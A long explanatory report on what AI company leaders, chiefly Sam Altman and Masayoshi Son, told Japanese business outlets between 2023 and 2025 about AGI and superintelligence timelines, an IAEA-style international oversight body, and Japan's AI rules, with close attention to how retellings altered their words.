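# What AI company leaders told Japan's business press, 2023 to 2025

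## The outlets, the speakers and the visits that produced the interviews

Between April 2023 and the end of 2025, the heads of several AI companies talked to Japanese newspapers and magazines about how soon AI would match human abilities, what rules governments should set for it and what Japan would do in the new industry. Japan mattered to these companies early. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chose Tokyo for his first trip abroad after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A year after that trip, OpenAI (2024) announced its first Asian office, also in Tokyo, and in 2025 it formed a joint venture with SoftBank Group, chaired by Masayoshi Son. Japan also chaired the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, in 2023, so its politicians had their own reasons to want such visitors.

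Many of the Japanese originals require a subscription, and readers abroad usually read short summaries on other sites instead. These summaries can differ considerably from the originals.

### The outlets

The Nihon Keizai Shimbun, or Nikkei, is Japan's main business daily. Its parent company also publishes Nikkei Asia, in English, and owns the Financial Times. Nikkei Asia's *Japanese Nikkei Online Edition reaches 1 million paid subscribers* (2024) gives figures for December 2024 of 1.01 million paying readers for the Japanese website and 3.7 million digital subscriptions for the whole group. Much of the recent growth comes from companies, which buy access for information and staff training. Nikkei's *MEDIA DATA 2017* (2017) lists top executives, middle managers, financial specialists and policymakers among the paper's readers. Its claim to reach "the vast majority" of top executives may be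 outdated or exaggerated, since it is an old brochure for advertisers.

Staff move between Nikkei and its English-language sister publication, Nikkei Asia. In a profile, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan describes Akito Tanaka, Nikkei Asia's editor-in-chief, as a Nikkei reporter of more than 20 years who once covered Silicon Valley. The same interview can therefore appear in both publications, in different languages, and people who retell it often credit the wrong one.

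Nikkei Business is a separate weekly magazine from the same group. Its publisher, Nikkei BP (2026), reports a circulation of 122,622 and a price of 28,050 yen for 48 issues. About three quarters of subscribers are section managers or above, and 39% are general managers, directors or executives. OSU Libraries, at Ohio State University, name it one of Japan's three leading business magazines, alongside Weekly Toyo Keizai and Weekly Diamond.

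Weekly Toyo Keizai dates from 1895, and its publisher, Toyo Keizai, calls it the oldest weekly magazine in Japan. Unlike Nikkei's site, the company's website, Toyo Keizai Online, is free and funded by advertising. It began in 2003 as a subscription service, and Toyo Keizai rebuilt it as a free site in November 2012. The publisher puts monthly page views at about 100 million on one page and 200 million in its pitch to advertisers. Weekly Diamond became a subscription-only magazine in April 2025. Diamond's *「週刊ダイヤモンド」「Diamond WEEKLY」メディアデータ* (2025), a fact sheet for advertisers, reports that 29.5% of surveyed subscribers run a company. Trade weeklies have a narrower readership than these general titles. Weekly BCN, for example, is a paper for firms that resell and install computer systems.

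Anyone can check a quotation from a free Toyo Keizai Online article, but checking one from Nikkei usually requires a subscription. Web searches turn up no Toyo Keizai interview with Altman, though the magazine may still have run one. The Japanese outlet with an openly readable conversation is the design magazine Axis, which published a three-way talk with Altman from his visit to Tokyo in autumn 2025.

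### The speakers and their terms

Altman appears most often in the coverage of these visits. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Like Altman, he heads a laboratory that trains some of the most capable AI systems. Son speaks as an owner and financier. SoftBank Group invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and finances data centres, although its telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., also builds its own models. When Son predicts superintelligence, he is also describing the future market for what he has bought. Altman and Amodei have money at stake too, but they can see unreleased systems in their own laboratories.

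The speakers repeatedly used two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but speakers and the documents around them define it differently. NDTV's *Not Surprising At All*, a news report from February 2025, defined it as systems that surpass human performance on all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a white paper from the AI project team of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, defines it only as "general-purpose AI" and adds that experts fear people could lose control of it. A forecast of "AGI in a few years" is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker defines the term. ASI means AI far beyond any human, which Son puts at 10,000 times human intelligence.

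### Three kinds of record

Altman was in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, and three kinds of evidence about his views date from that day. Nikkei published an exclusive interview with him, and he also answered questions from a group of reporters. OpenAI and SoftBank had also invited more than 500 Japanese companies to an event about their joint plans, according to Bloomingbit's *OpenAI Developer "DeepSeek, Not New"… Developing AI Dedicated Device*, a Korea Economic Daily story.

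An interview with a single outlet usually gives the most detail, because the reporter can follow up and raise subjects the guest would have skipped. It is also the hardest to check, because that outlet holds the recording, chooses the extracts and, in Japan, normally translates them. If an English-speaking executive talks to a Japanese paper and another outlet then translates the printed Japanese back into English, the quoted words are no longer the executive's own. The gist may well survive, but a distinction such as that between "hope to" and "will" may be lost.

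Remarks to a group of reporters tend to be shorter and blander, but several people write them down, so a reader can compare versions. Speeches at company events are often recorded, so the exact wording is available, but the speaker chooses the subject and the audience is mostly customers or shareholders. Such a speech is good evidence of what a company wanted Japan to hear, but much weaker evidence that the speaker could defend the claim under questioning.

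### Altman in Tokyo, 10 April 2023

Altman visited Japan while ChatGPT was under regulatory scrutiny in Europe. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data while it investigated a suspected breach of privacy rules, which took the chatbot offline in Italy. Britain, Germany, France and Canada had announced their own investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* (2023), an Observer article, contrasts the Italian order with Tokyo's welcome. It reports that on 29 March a member of parliament asked Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a question written by ChatGPT, then displayed the chatbot's answer next to Kishida's, which the prime minister joked was better.

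Shortly before Altman met Kishida, Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary and top government spokesman, said Japan would consider using tools such as ChatGPT to lighten civil servants' workload once it had dealt with worries about confidential data and leaks, according to Aaj English TV's *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida*. Taro Kono, the digital minister, had been more cautious the previous Friday. He hoped AI would help reform government work, but thought public offices could not adopt ChatGPT soon because it produced falsehoods.

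Matsuno said that Kishida and Altman exchanged views on the technology's progress and merits and on its risks, including privacy and copyright infringement, according to the Reuters report in Arab News Japan, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). Altman told reporters that they had discussed "the upsides of this technology and how to mitigate the downsides". In the Taipei Times report, he added that they had talked about being thoughtful about the risks and making AI "as good for people as we can make it". Kyodo News, as relayed by LatestLY, reported him as saying that Kishida showed an interest in the technology. The two accounts are consistent, but only Matsuno named specific risks. ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023), a digest published three days later, reports that Altman vowed to work with officials on user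 privacy. That promise is missing from the Reuters, Kyodo and Taipei Times reports of the day, so it needs better support before anyone relies on it.

News outlets described Altman's plans for an office in Japan differently, even though a whole group of reporters heard his statement. Reuters wrote that he was "considering" an office, and the Taipei Times that OpenAI was "looking at" one. Kyodo wrote that the company was "planning to open" one, and the Observer that Altman "announced plans". The cautious wording is probably right for that day, even though the office did open a year later. His promise to improve the models for Japanese language and culture is better supported, since Reuters, Kyodo and the Taipei Times all report it.

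Altman also said that more than a million people in Japan used ChatGPT every day. The number is plausible given the attention ChatGPT was getting, but the only source for it is a chief executive on a sales trip, and the Observer article gives no independent count.

Altman then went to the headquarters of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). According to Reuters, he said there that he hoped Japan, as a geopolitical power, would play a role both in adopting AI and in making rules for it. An annex to the party's 2024 white paper confirms the visit, listing him as the speaker at the AI project team's session on 10 April 2023, on the use of ChatGPT and similar AI. Neither Reuters nor the annex records any specific proposals to the lawmakers.

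The session was the first of 33 that the annex lists up to March 2024. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, addressed the team in December 2023, and OpenAI sent a speaker again in February 2024. By its own count, the LDP team consulted more than 80 experts over the year, and it named three of them in its main text: Altman, Huang and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Company leaders briefed the people who wrote the governing party's AI policy as well as talking to the press, and on this first visit they did both within hours.

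### Nikkei's interview of January 2025

Altman's best-known interview with a Japanese paper took place on 27 January 2025, and Nikkei published it on 3 February. Nikkei's original does not come up in open searches. The fullest open account is The Asia Business Daily's *Altman*, and Bloomingbit's story reports much of the same material. Both mostly separate Altman's statements from Nikkei's interpretation, so his statements can be listed.

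| Subject | What Altman said | How Nikkei read it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI device | AI changes how people deal with computers, so they need a new device; OpenAI will work with partners; voice control is key | OpenAI wants to lead in both software and hardware, as Google did in the internet era |
| Chips | OpenAI is developing them in-house; he gave no details | The chips will probably go into OpenAI's data centres |
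| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company | It has a good model, but OpenAI had reached that level some time before; China is catching up, and authoritarian states could misuse AI | No reading reported |
| Stargate, the $500 billion plan for AI data centres in the United States | It covers infrastructure from end to end, with room for partners at every level, semiconductors included | OpenAI and SoftBank's plan for data centres in Japan amounts to a Japanese version |
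| Safety oversight | The world should have an international body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent | No reading reported |

Other sites picked up the story within hours, mostly because of the device. BGR's *Sam Altman wants his upcoming ChatGPT AI device to replace your smartphone* (2025) says that Altman was in Japan, "where he talked to Nikkei Asia". He was in Japan that day, but the conversation had taken place a week earlier, and neither Korean account places it in Japan. The most likely explanation is that BGR, which credits another website for the quotation, combined the publication date with Altman's whereabouts. This small error presents a prepared interview, given before a business trip, as something he said on the spot in Tokyo.

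BGR also wrote that Altman had "finally said it out loud" that OpenAI wanted to "replace smartphones". In both Korean accounts, that phrase is the journalists' own and appears in the headline or the opening paragraph. They attribute a milder statement to Altman, that AI calls for a new kind of device. *After Mark Zuckerberg, the CEO of OpenAI also wants to replace*, from the German gaming site Mein-MMO, says he hinted at the biggest technological innovation since the iPhone. The Asia Business Daily makes a similar comparison but doesn't attribute it to him. Altman may well have believed both things. By November 2025 he was making the iPhone comparison himself, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. But the Tokyo conversation that autumn, published in Axis as *How we live with AI as a "neighbor*, was about loving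 smartphones while finding them noisy and intrusive, and about hardware that would still take some time to ship. The retellings are not enough to show that Altman planned in January 2025 to do away with the smartphone.

Android Authority's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive's future AI device* (2025) also changed what Altman said about chips. It reported him as saying that OpenAI was developing "its own silicon for AI devices". (Ive, a former Apple designer, is working with OpenAI on the hardware.) In the Korean accounts, Altman confirms in-house chips without saying what they are for, and Nikkei guesses that they are for data centres. The retelling combined two separate answers into a third. This matters more than the error about place, because chips for gadgets and chips for data centres imply different businesses, with different rivals and suppliers.

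Translation also affects the wording of the quotations. BGR quotes Altman as saying "We hope to do it in partnership", with Ive's name added in brackets. The Asia Business Daily has "We will promote it through partnerships", and Bloomingbit has "It will be made through collaboration". The Korean versions were probably translated from English into Japanese, then Korean, then back into English. BGR got the place wrong, but its wording may be closest to what Altman said because it credits Nikkei's English edition.

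Altman's comments on DeepSeek help show how much the setting shaped his tone, because he talked about the company three times in eight days. On 27 January, he told Nikkei that its model was good but nothing new. On 30 January, he said that DeepSeek had done a "couple of really nice things" but that people had "wildly overstated" it, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. On 3 February, he told reporters in Tokyo that it was "certainly an impressive model" and that OpenAI was glad of the competition and had no plans to sue, according to The Business Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek*. His position that DeepSeek was good and OpenAI would stay ahead barely changed, but his warmth varied. Because Nikkei held its interview for a week, his cooler remark to the paper and his friendlier one in Tokyo reached readers on the same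 day.

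## Forecasts of human-level AI and superintelligence

Between October 2023 and February 2025, Son gave Japanese audiences three main forecasts of when AGI would arrive, each with a much earlier date than the one before. He gave all three on stage at events that SoftBank ran or helped to run, where hardly anyone pressed him on them.

### Son's forecasts in order

On 4 October 2023, Son told SoftBank World, the group's annual conference for business customers, that AGI would arrive within ten years and ASI in twenty. Reuters noted that he had talked about AGI for years, usually as the "singularity", but had never before given a timeline. Son said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, which was wrong. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) cited Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as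 early as 2025.

The goldfish in Taylor's headline came from the same speech. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Tokyo school handout on entrepreneurs, summarizes the speech in detail, in Japanese. Son showed a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it the letters "abc". Later he said the gap between ASI and people would be like that between people and goldfish, and asked his listeners whether they would use AI or become goldfish left behind by the times. Taylor also reports an earlier date, saying AI would be ten times as intelligent as all humanity by 2030. Neither Reuters nor the handout gives that date, so "within ten years" is the safer reading.

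The official transcript of SoftBank Group's 2024 shareholder meeting, *第44回定時株主総会*, is the best record of any of these forecasts. At the meeting, on 21 June 2024, Son said he thought AGI would come within three to five years and ASI in "around" ten (10年前後). He said ASI would result from many AGIs linking up like nerve cells. He also called his earlier public forecast of AGI within about ten years modest and conservative, and said he had really expected it sooner.

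English-language coverage made Son's forecast sound more exact. AI News (2024) reported him as saying that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. Son did not give those years in the transcript, so a journalist probably arrived at them by rounding.

At SoftBank World in October 2024, Junichi Miyakawa, the president of SoftBank Corp., said that AGI might come "within a few years" and ASI within ten (SoftBank, 2024). He recalled predicting in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2025, and thought it might already have done so. Later that month, Son told an investment conference in Riyadh that ASI would exist by 2035 and would take hundreds of billions of dollars to build (Reuters, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, 2024).

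On 3 February 2025, at the joint event with OpenAI in Tokyo, Son said that AGI would arrive "much sooner than two years", in Axios' paraphrase (*OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents*), and that large Japanese corporations would get it first. *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon*, from the German technology site heise online, gives a looser version, in which he expected AGI sooner than the two or three years he had previously predicted. If heise online's version is right, he had already shortened his forecast once since June 2024.

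Son then stopped giving a date for AGI, at least in his main message to shareholders. In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, dated 27 June 2025, the day of the shareholder meeting, he wrote only that intelligence surpassing that of humans was "on the verge of becoming reality". He now applied the ten-year horizon to his company, which he wanted to become the world's leading provider of ASI platforms by about 2035.

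| Occasion | AGI forecast | In calendar dates | What AGI meant | ASI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank World, 4 October 2023 | Within 10 years | By October 2033 | 10 times the sum of all human intelligence | In 20 years, or 2043 |
| Shareholder meeting, 21 June 2024 | In 3 to 5 years | June 2027 to June 2029 | 1 to 10 times one human | In around 10 years, or about 2034 |
| Riyadh, 29 October 2024 | None reported | – | – | By 2035 |
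| Tokyo, 3 February 2025 | Much sooner than 2 years | Before February 2027 | No definition reported | None reported |
| Message to shareholders, 27 June 2025 | No date | – | – | No date for ASI itself |

### How far the date moved

Son's first forecast put the arrival of AGI no later than October 2033, his second no later than June 2029, and his third no later than February 2027. The latest date therefore became 80 months earlier in the 16 months between the first and third forecasts.

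Son moved his AGI deadline forward by about 52 months between October 2023 and June 2024, and by about 28 more between then and February 2025, for a total of 80. Under heise online's looser wording, the last deadline could be as late as February 2028, which would make the total shift 68 months. If Son was being modest in October 2023 and already expected AGI well before 2033, the first shift in his opinion was smaller than the shift in his public statements. The only evidence for this is his own later remark.

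In June 2024 he moved his ASI forecast from 2043 to about 2034, and he kept it there even when he brought his AGI forecast forward again. This is odd, because he had told shareholders that AGIs would stimulate one another and speed up progress without stopping, so an earlier AGI should mean an earlier ASI. Most likely, he used "ten years" as a round number for a long way off and did not calculate it from the AGI date.

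### Did the bar move?

In 2023, Son defined AGI as ten times the sum of all human intelligence. This definition appears in English in Reuters and in Japanese in the Kita City handout, so it is not a translation error. Eight months later, he told shareholders that AGI was on the level of a human being. He said that one times human intelligence would be ordinary and ten times would be a genius, but both still counted as human. SoftBank's annual report for 2024 also compares AGI to a human genius.

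Taken literally, the numbers differ enormously. The world has about eight billion people, so the 2023 definition of AGI, ten times the sum of their intelligence, is equivalent to 80 billion people. The 2024 definition requires the equivalent of between one and ten people. Even ASI as defined in 2024 falls short of AGI as defined in 2023, since 10,000 times a genius is only 100,000 people if one genius equals ten ordinary people. Intelligence does not add up like this, but it is hard to see what else a "sum" could mean.

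Son also changed his mind about what AGI would do. In the 2023 speech, he said it would transform every industry, along with education, human relationships and people's outlook on life. In 2024 he said that AGI would not require people to change how they live, and Verdict quotes him in English as saying "we don't need to change the structure of human lifestyle". In both speeches he expected a technology that would transform society in about ten years, but he called it AGI in 2023 and ASI in 2024. On this reading, much of the first 52-month shift is a change of label.

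Relabelling can't explain the whole change, though. Son presented the 2024 forecast as a correction of his earlier AGI date, and he brought ASI forward by nine years. The change between June 2024 and February 2025 also has a plausible technical cause, because in that period OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in stages before they answer. But heise online suspected that Son had changed his definition again, moving closer to that of Altman, who had said in December 2024 that AGI would matter much less than most people thought. None of the reports of the February event includes Son's definition, so the two effects can't be separated.

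His colleagues did not keep to one definition of AGI either. At SoftBank World 2024, less than four months after Son had lowered his threshold for AGI, Miyakawa still described it as "10 times the intelligence of humanity". The two men gave roughly similar dates for very different levels of AI.

### What "10,000 times" could measure

Son explained the basis for the figure in the goldfish speech. According to the Kita City handout, he said a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human. An AI 10,000 times more intelligent than people would then compare to humans as humans compare to goldfish.

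The neuron ratio compares one goldfish with one human, but in that speech Son applied it to ASI and all of humanity. He had also just told the same audience that intelligence depends on both hardware (the number of neurons) and software (what the brain has learned), so by his own account 10,000 times the neurons would not amount to 10,000 times the intelligence.

Other measures don't work any better. Computers have long calculated more than 10,000 times faster than people, so if speed were the measure, ASI would already exist. Son ruled out counting how many people's work a system does when he told shareholders that he did not mean 10,000 people's worth. IQ scores don't work because they rank people against one another, and a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of 100.

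In June 2024, Son said that he had chosen the figure of 10,000 times himself and that nobody else had put a number on ASI. He added that 100 times would do, since people would be no match for it either way. One shareholder asked for the logic behind the figure and pointed out that computers already exceeded it in speed. This is question 19 in SoftBank Group's *株主総会専用システムを通じて株主さまから事前または株主総会当日の質問締め切りまでに寄せられたご質問等*, a list of questions that shareholders submitted online. The transcript shows that Son did not take the question on stage.

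The figure of 10,000 times is best read as meaning "beyond comparison". That makes the ASI forecast nearly impossible to test, because nobody could show in 2035 that a system was 10,000 times smarter than a person, or only 500 times. In his 2025 message, Son defined ASI as AI that "surpasses the human brain". This definition is easier to test, but its threshold is so much lower that it overlaps with most definitions of AGI.

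### Altman in Tokyo on 3 February 2025

Altman shared the stage with Son on the day of the third forecast but, according to reports of the event, gave no date for AGI. He called AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, the "next evolution beyond ChatGPT". He expected rapid progress, and said that in a few years people would be amazed at how bad o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, had been. In his talk with Son, described in SoftBank (2025), he said a company's own agent would need access to the company's systems and code, and as much context as an employee has. He warned that this would take a lot of customisation for each company. Son compared companies with and without such agents to countries with and without electricity.

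Altman and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, also took questions at the University of Tokyo that day from 36 students of subjects from engineering to philosophy. Students were less likely than executives to be buyers, and Altman sounded calmer with them. According to the University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025), he said that "in some sense, everything will change", but that what it means to be human would not change at all. Jobs would be different, but "we'll still function very much the same". He and Weil told the students that they would not outdo AI at specific skills and should learn to work out what people want and to adapt quickly. *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025), from the university centre that hosted the talk, adds that both men expected AI to transform education in the very near future.

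In clips of the talk, Altman told the students that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth in the world at competitive programming and that o3 ranked 175th. He said an internal model was at about 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". This was the most testable thing he said, but neither university account includes it. He also said that a coding agent still needed a lot of research.

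This forecast held up well. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second to a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, in one division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other division. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11 (Willison, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI's system beat every human in both AtCoder divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The comparison is inexact because Altman was talking about a ranking and these are single contests. He was right within the year if judged by the university contest, and about seven months early if judged by the harder AtCoder test.

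It is also the closest thing to a dated forecast from anyone but the SoftBank executives. In coverage that isn't paywalled, there is no record of Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis or OpenAI Japan president Tadao Nagasaki giving a Japanese outlet or audience a date for AGI. One of them may have done so in a paywalled interview.

### Son's interest in being believed

The obvious objection to Son's forecasts is that he makes money if people believe them. SoftBank owns a stake in OpenAI and most of Arm, whose chip designs go into phones and data centres. Arm alone made up more than half the value of SoftBank's holdings in June 2024. If investors expect superintelligence soon, these assets become more valuable, and SoftBank can borrow and raise money more easily.

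The settings fit this objection. In Riyadh, Son gave both a date and a price for ASI to an audience of financiers. In Tokyo, at the launch of a product for large Japanese companies, he told them that companies like them would get AGI first. At the 2024 meeting, one shareholder brought up press reports that a large investor wanted SoftBank to buy back shares. Son had already told shareholders that buybacks and dividends were small matters beside his mission to bring about ASI, so the forecast gave him a reason not to return cash to them.

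Son's defenders can reply that he has bet his own company on the idea. In the 2025 message he wrote that he was "going all in—staking everything on the world of ASI". He was investing in AI, whereas a cynic would have promoted it and sold. He also told shareholders in 2024 that he had been ready to invest one trillion yen in OpenAI before Altman chose Microsoft's money instead, although this is only his account.

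The bet suggests that he means what he says, but it is much weaker evidence that he is right, since he has believed just as firmly in things that failed. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, sets his huge success with the Chinese retailer Alibaba against the office-rental company WeWork and his Vision Fund's record losses of $27 billion and $32 billion in successive years. Reuters noted in 2023 that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but those about the internet of things had not.

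"Everything" is also an exaggeration. Son told the 2024 meeting that SoftBank keeps its debts below 25% of the value of its holdings, and that if it lost a trillion yen on something like WeWork, he would only have to apologise. The commitment to OpenAI in his 2025 message, up to $32.2 billion, was about 15% of SoftBank's net assets at the time. The reply answers the charge that he is insincere, but it makes the conflict of interest worse, because the larger the bet grows, the more he needs other people to share his belief.

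### The forecasts in late 2026

As of December 2026, Son's last deadline for AGI is two months away. Whether his forecast comes true depends on how AGI is defined. AI already beats the best human programmers in contests, but the people who follow the field most closely don't think it has reached human level in all areas.

Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he still expected AGI around 2030, but now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*). He said coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but AI systems were not yet improving on their own. He too has a stake in AI, and he admitted to choosing "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists pay attention.

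The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The chance by February 2027 must be a good deal lower, so on a demanding definition Son's third forecast will probably be too early, though perhaps not by much.

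His June 2024 forecast, mid-2027 to mid-2029, looks best because it covers much of what the AI Futures Project expects and the early end of Hassabis's range. His first forecast, by October 2033, now looks cautious if AGI means the human-level system he described in 2024. But in 2023 he described AGI as having ten times the intelligence of all humanity combined, and neither Hassabis nor the AI Futures Project gives a date for that.

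Son now talks about what SoftBank should own when ASI comes. In June 2026, according to Financial News (2026), he compared the AI industry to the board game Othello, where a player needs the four corners, and said the industry's corners are AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots.

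## What the leaders said about regulation

Altman told Japanese audiences who he thought should oversee AGI, though he gave them no date for it. In these conversations, "regulation" could mean international oversight of the most advanced systems, national rules for AI companies, or copyright. An executive can want strict rules in one area and loose rules in another, so a report that one "called for regulation" is hard to interpret on its own.

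### Altman's call for an international body

On 12 June 2023, two months after his first visit, Altman spoke to students at Keio University in Tokyo, late in a tour of capital cities. He had begun the tour doubting that governments could soon work together on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Now he was "quite optimistic we can get it done", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023). He offered little evidence, saying only that all his conversations had "progressed quite well".

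Governments cooperated quickly, but only on voluntary measures. Three weeks before the Keio talk, the G7 summit in Hiroshima had launched the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of 2023, it had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with no inspectors to check whether companies follow them.

Altman wanted something stronger, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) noted that both he and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had proposed one by June 2023. Altman repeated the call by video link to a summit in Dubai in February 2024, according to DT Next's *AI dangerous due to societal misalignments*. The proposal he made to Nikkei in January 2025 was therefore well over a year old and not devised for Japan.

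In the Nikkei interview, Altman proposed an international organisation to oversee the safety of AI development, in connection with worries that deregulation under President Trump would make AI less safe. "There have been international frameworks for important technologies before, and AI is no different," he said, in The Asia Business Daily's translation. He expected discussion of the idea to pick up. The Asia Business Daily's account gives no details of which systems the organisation would inspect or what would happen to a country that refused.

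### What the atomic agency does, and how far AI resembles uranium

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state accepts inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors visit, take measurements and compare them with the declaration. Their reports go to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council. National regulators keep control of plant safety and energy policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that this system divides authority between the international and national levels more clearly than any of the other governance systems it compares.

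Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's report of an OpenAI staff meeting, describes how a similar system might work for AI. Developers could continue their research, but once a model reached a set level of capability they would have to accept international inspection and safety limits. Inspectors would need to know what a company was training, what dangerous abilities the model might have and whether the company had taken suitable precautions.

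The comparison between AI and nuclear technology works best for hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the process of training a model is tangible and can be inspected, though it accepts critics' objection that the finished model is software, which nobody can inspect as they would a stock of uranium. If past growth continues, the largest training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and will use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of top-end chips, which makes the sites hard to hide. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, likewise describes an agency that would track the supply of computing power, know where the biggest data centres were and inspect them.

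It works less well for the models themselves. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but they have no equivalent measurements for AI capabilities, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that a copy of the IAEA could reproduce "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". A trained model is also a file, so people can copy it without leaving the gap in stocks that a theft of uranium would. The argument from hardware also weakens if good models become cheap to train. In the same interview, Altman was discussing DeepSeek, which said it had matched one of OpenAI's best models at lower cost.

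The political conditions differ too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI's risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. It suggests that overlapping institutions may emerge instead of one agency. The bargain is also harder to copy because AI companies already sell most of their models abroad without asking the buyer's government to accept inspections.

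The IAEA itself has a mixed record. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends it as remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. In June 2025, Brundage cited the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that an AI agency would not be enough to prevent international crises. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month even though Iran was under IAEA safeguards.

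Afina and Lewis conclude that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI". That conclusion seems too strong for data centres, which inspectors could count and visit. But Altman asked for oversight of whether development is safe, and the nuclear precedent helps least with the judgement this requires about what an AI model can do.

### Whether the proposal fits with support for Trump

Altman told Nikkei in the same conversation that American leadership in AI "benefits the entire world" and that Trump "understands the importance of infrastructure construction". The Asia Business Daily presents this as support for the administration's AI policy, which it describes as promoting investment through deregulation. In the quoted remarks, however, Altman endorses only American leadership and the building of data centres, and doesn't mention dropping safety rules.

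On that reading, his two positions are compatible, because a government can make it easier to build data centres and still let inspectors into them. The IAEA is a precedent. It grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made in 1953, when the United States led the world in nuclear technology.

In practice they conflict, because an agency of this kind would need American consent, and the administration Altman was praising has refused it. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and again suggested a body like the IAEA (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). Brookings wrote in its analysis of the summit that the American administration rejects binding international rules and new international governance bodies, though it may be open to voluntary cooperation.

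OpenAI has since tried to reconcile the two positions. In September 2026, days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council, it asked the United States to lead on global standards (Constantin, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, 2026). Altman also confirmed that month that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model under a voluntary scheme, which can give officials access for up to 30 days before release. He said "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The White House does not plan to publish the scheme, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is.

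Altman seems to want international limits sincerely, provided they bind his rivals at the same time. His call for an agency could be empty, since nobody is about to create one, but the staff meeting in October 2026 is some evidence that he means it. According to Huxiu, he told employees that he preferred an IAEA-style body to a merger of the main laboratories, and that he opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop the rest. He also told them that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree.

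### Japan's rules for AI companies

Japan's politicians at first worried that their rules were too weak. The Liberal Democratic Party's project team published its first white paper, *The AI White Paper*, in April 2023, the same month Altman addressed the team. The team wrote that Japan had relied on non-binding rules since 2019, that this approach was now under strain, and that the country risked isolation. The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time.

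A year later, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted Japan to be "the world's most AI-friendly country", but still with some binding rules. The English summary of its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) proposes voluntary action by companies, backed by "soft law and minimum necessary hard law", and treats safety as a way to promote research and use. In February 2024, an LDP concept paper had recommended new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and a government paper did the same in May. The lawyer Hiroki Habuka describes both papers, and Japan's later turn to a lighter approach, in an analysis reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025).

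Parliament passed the resulting law on 28 May 2025. Under it, the prime minister heads an AI strategy headquarters, and the government must draw up a national AI plan, write guidelines in line with international norms and study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance and advice, but the law has no penalties.

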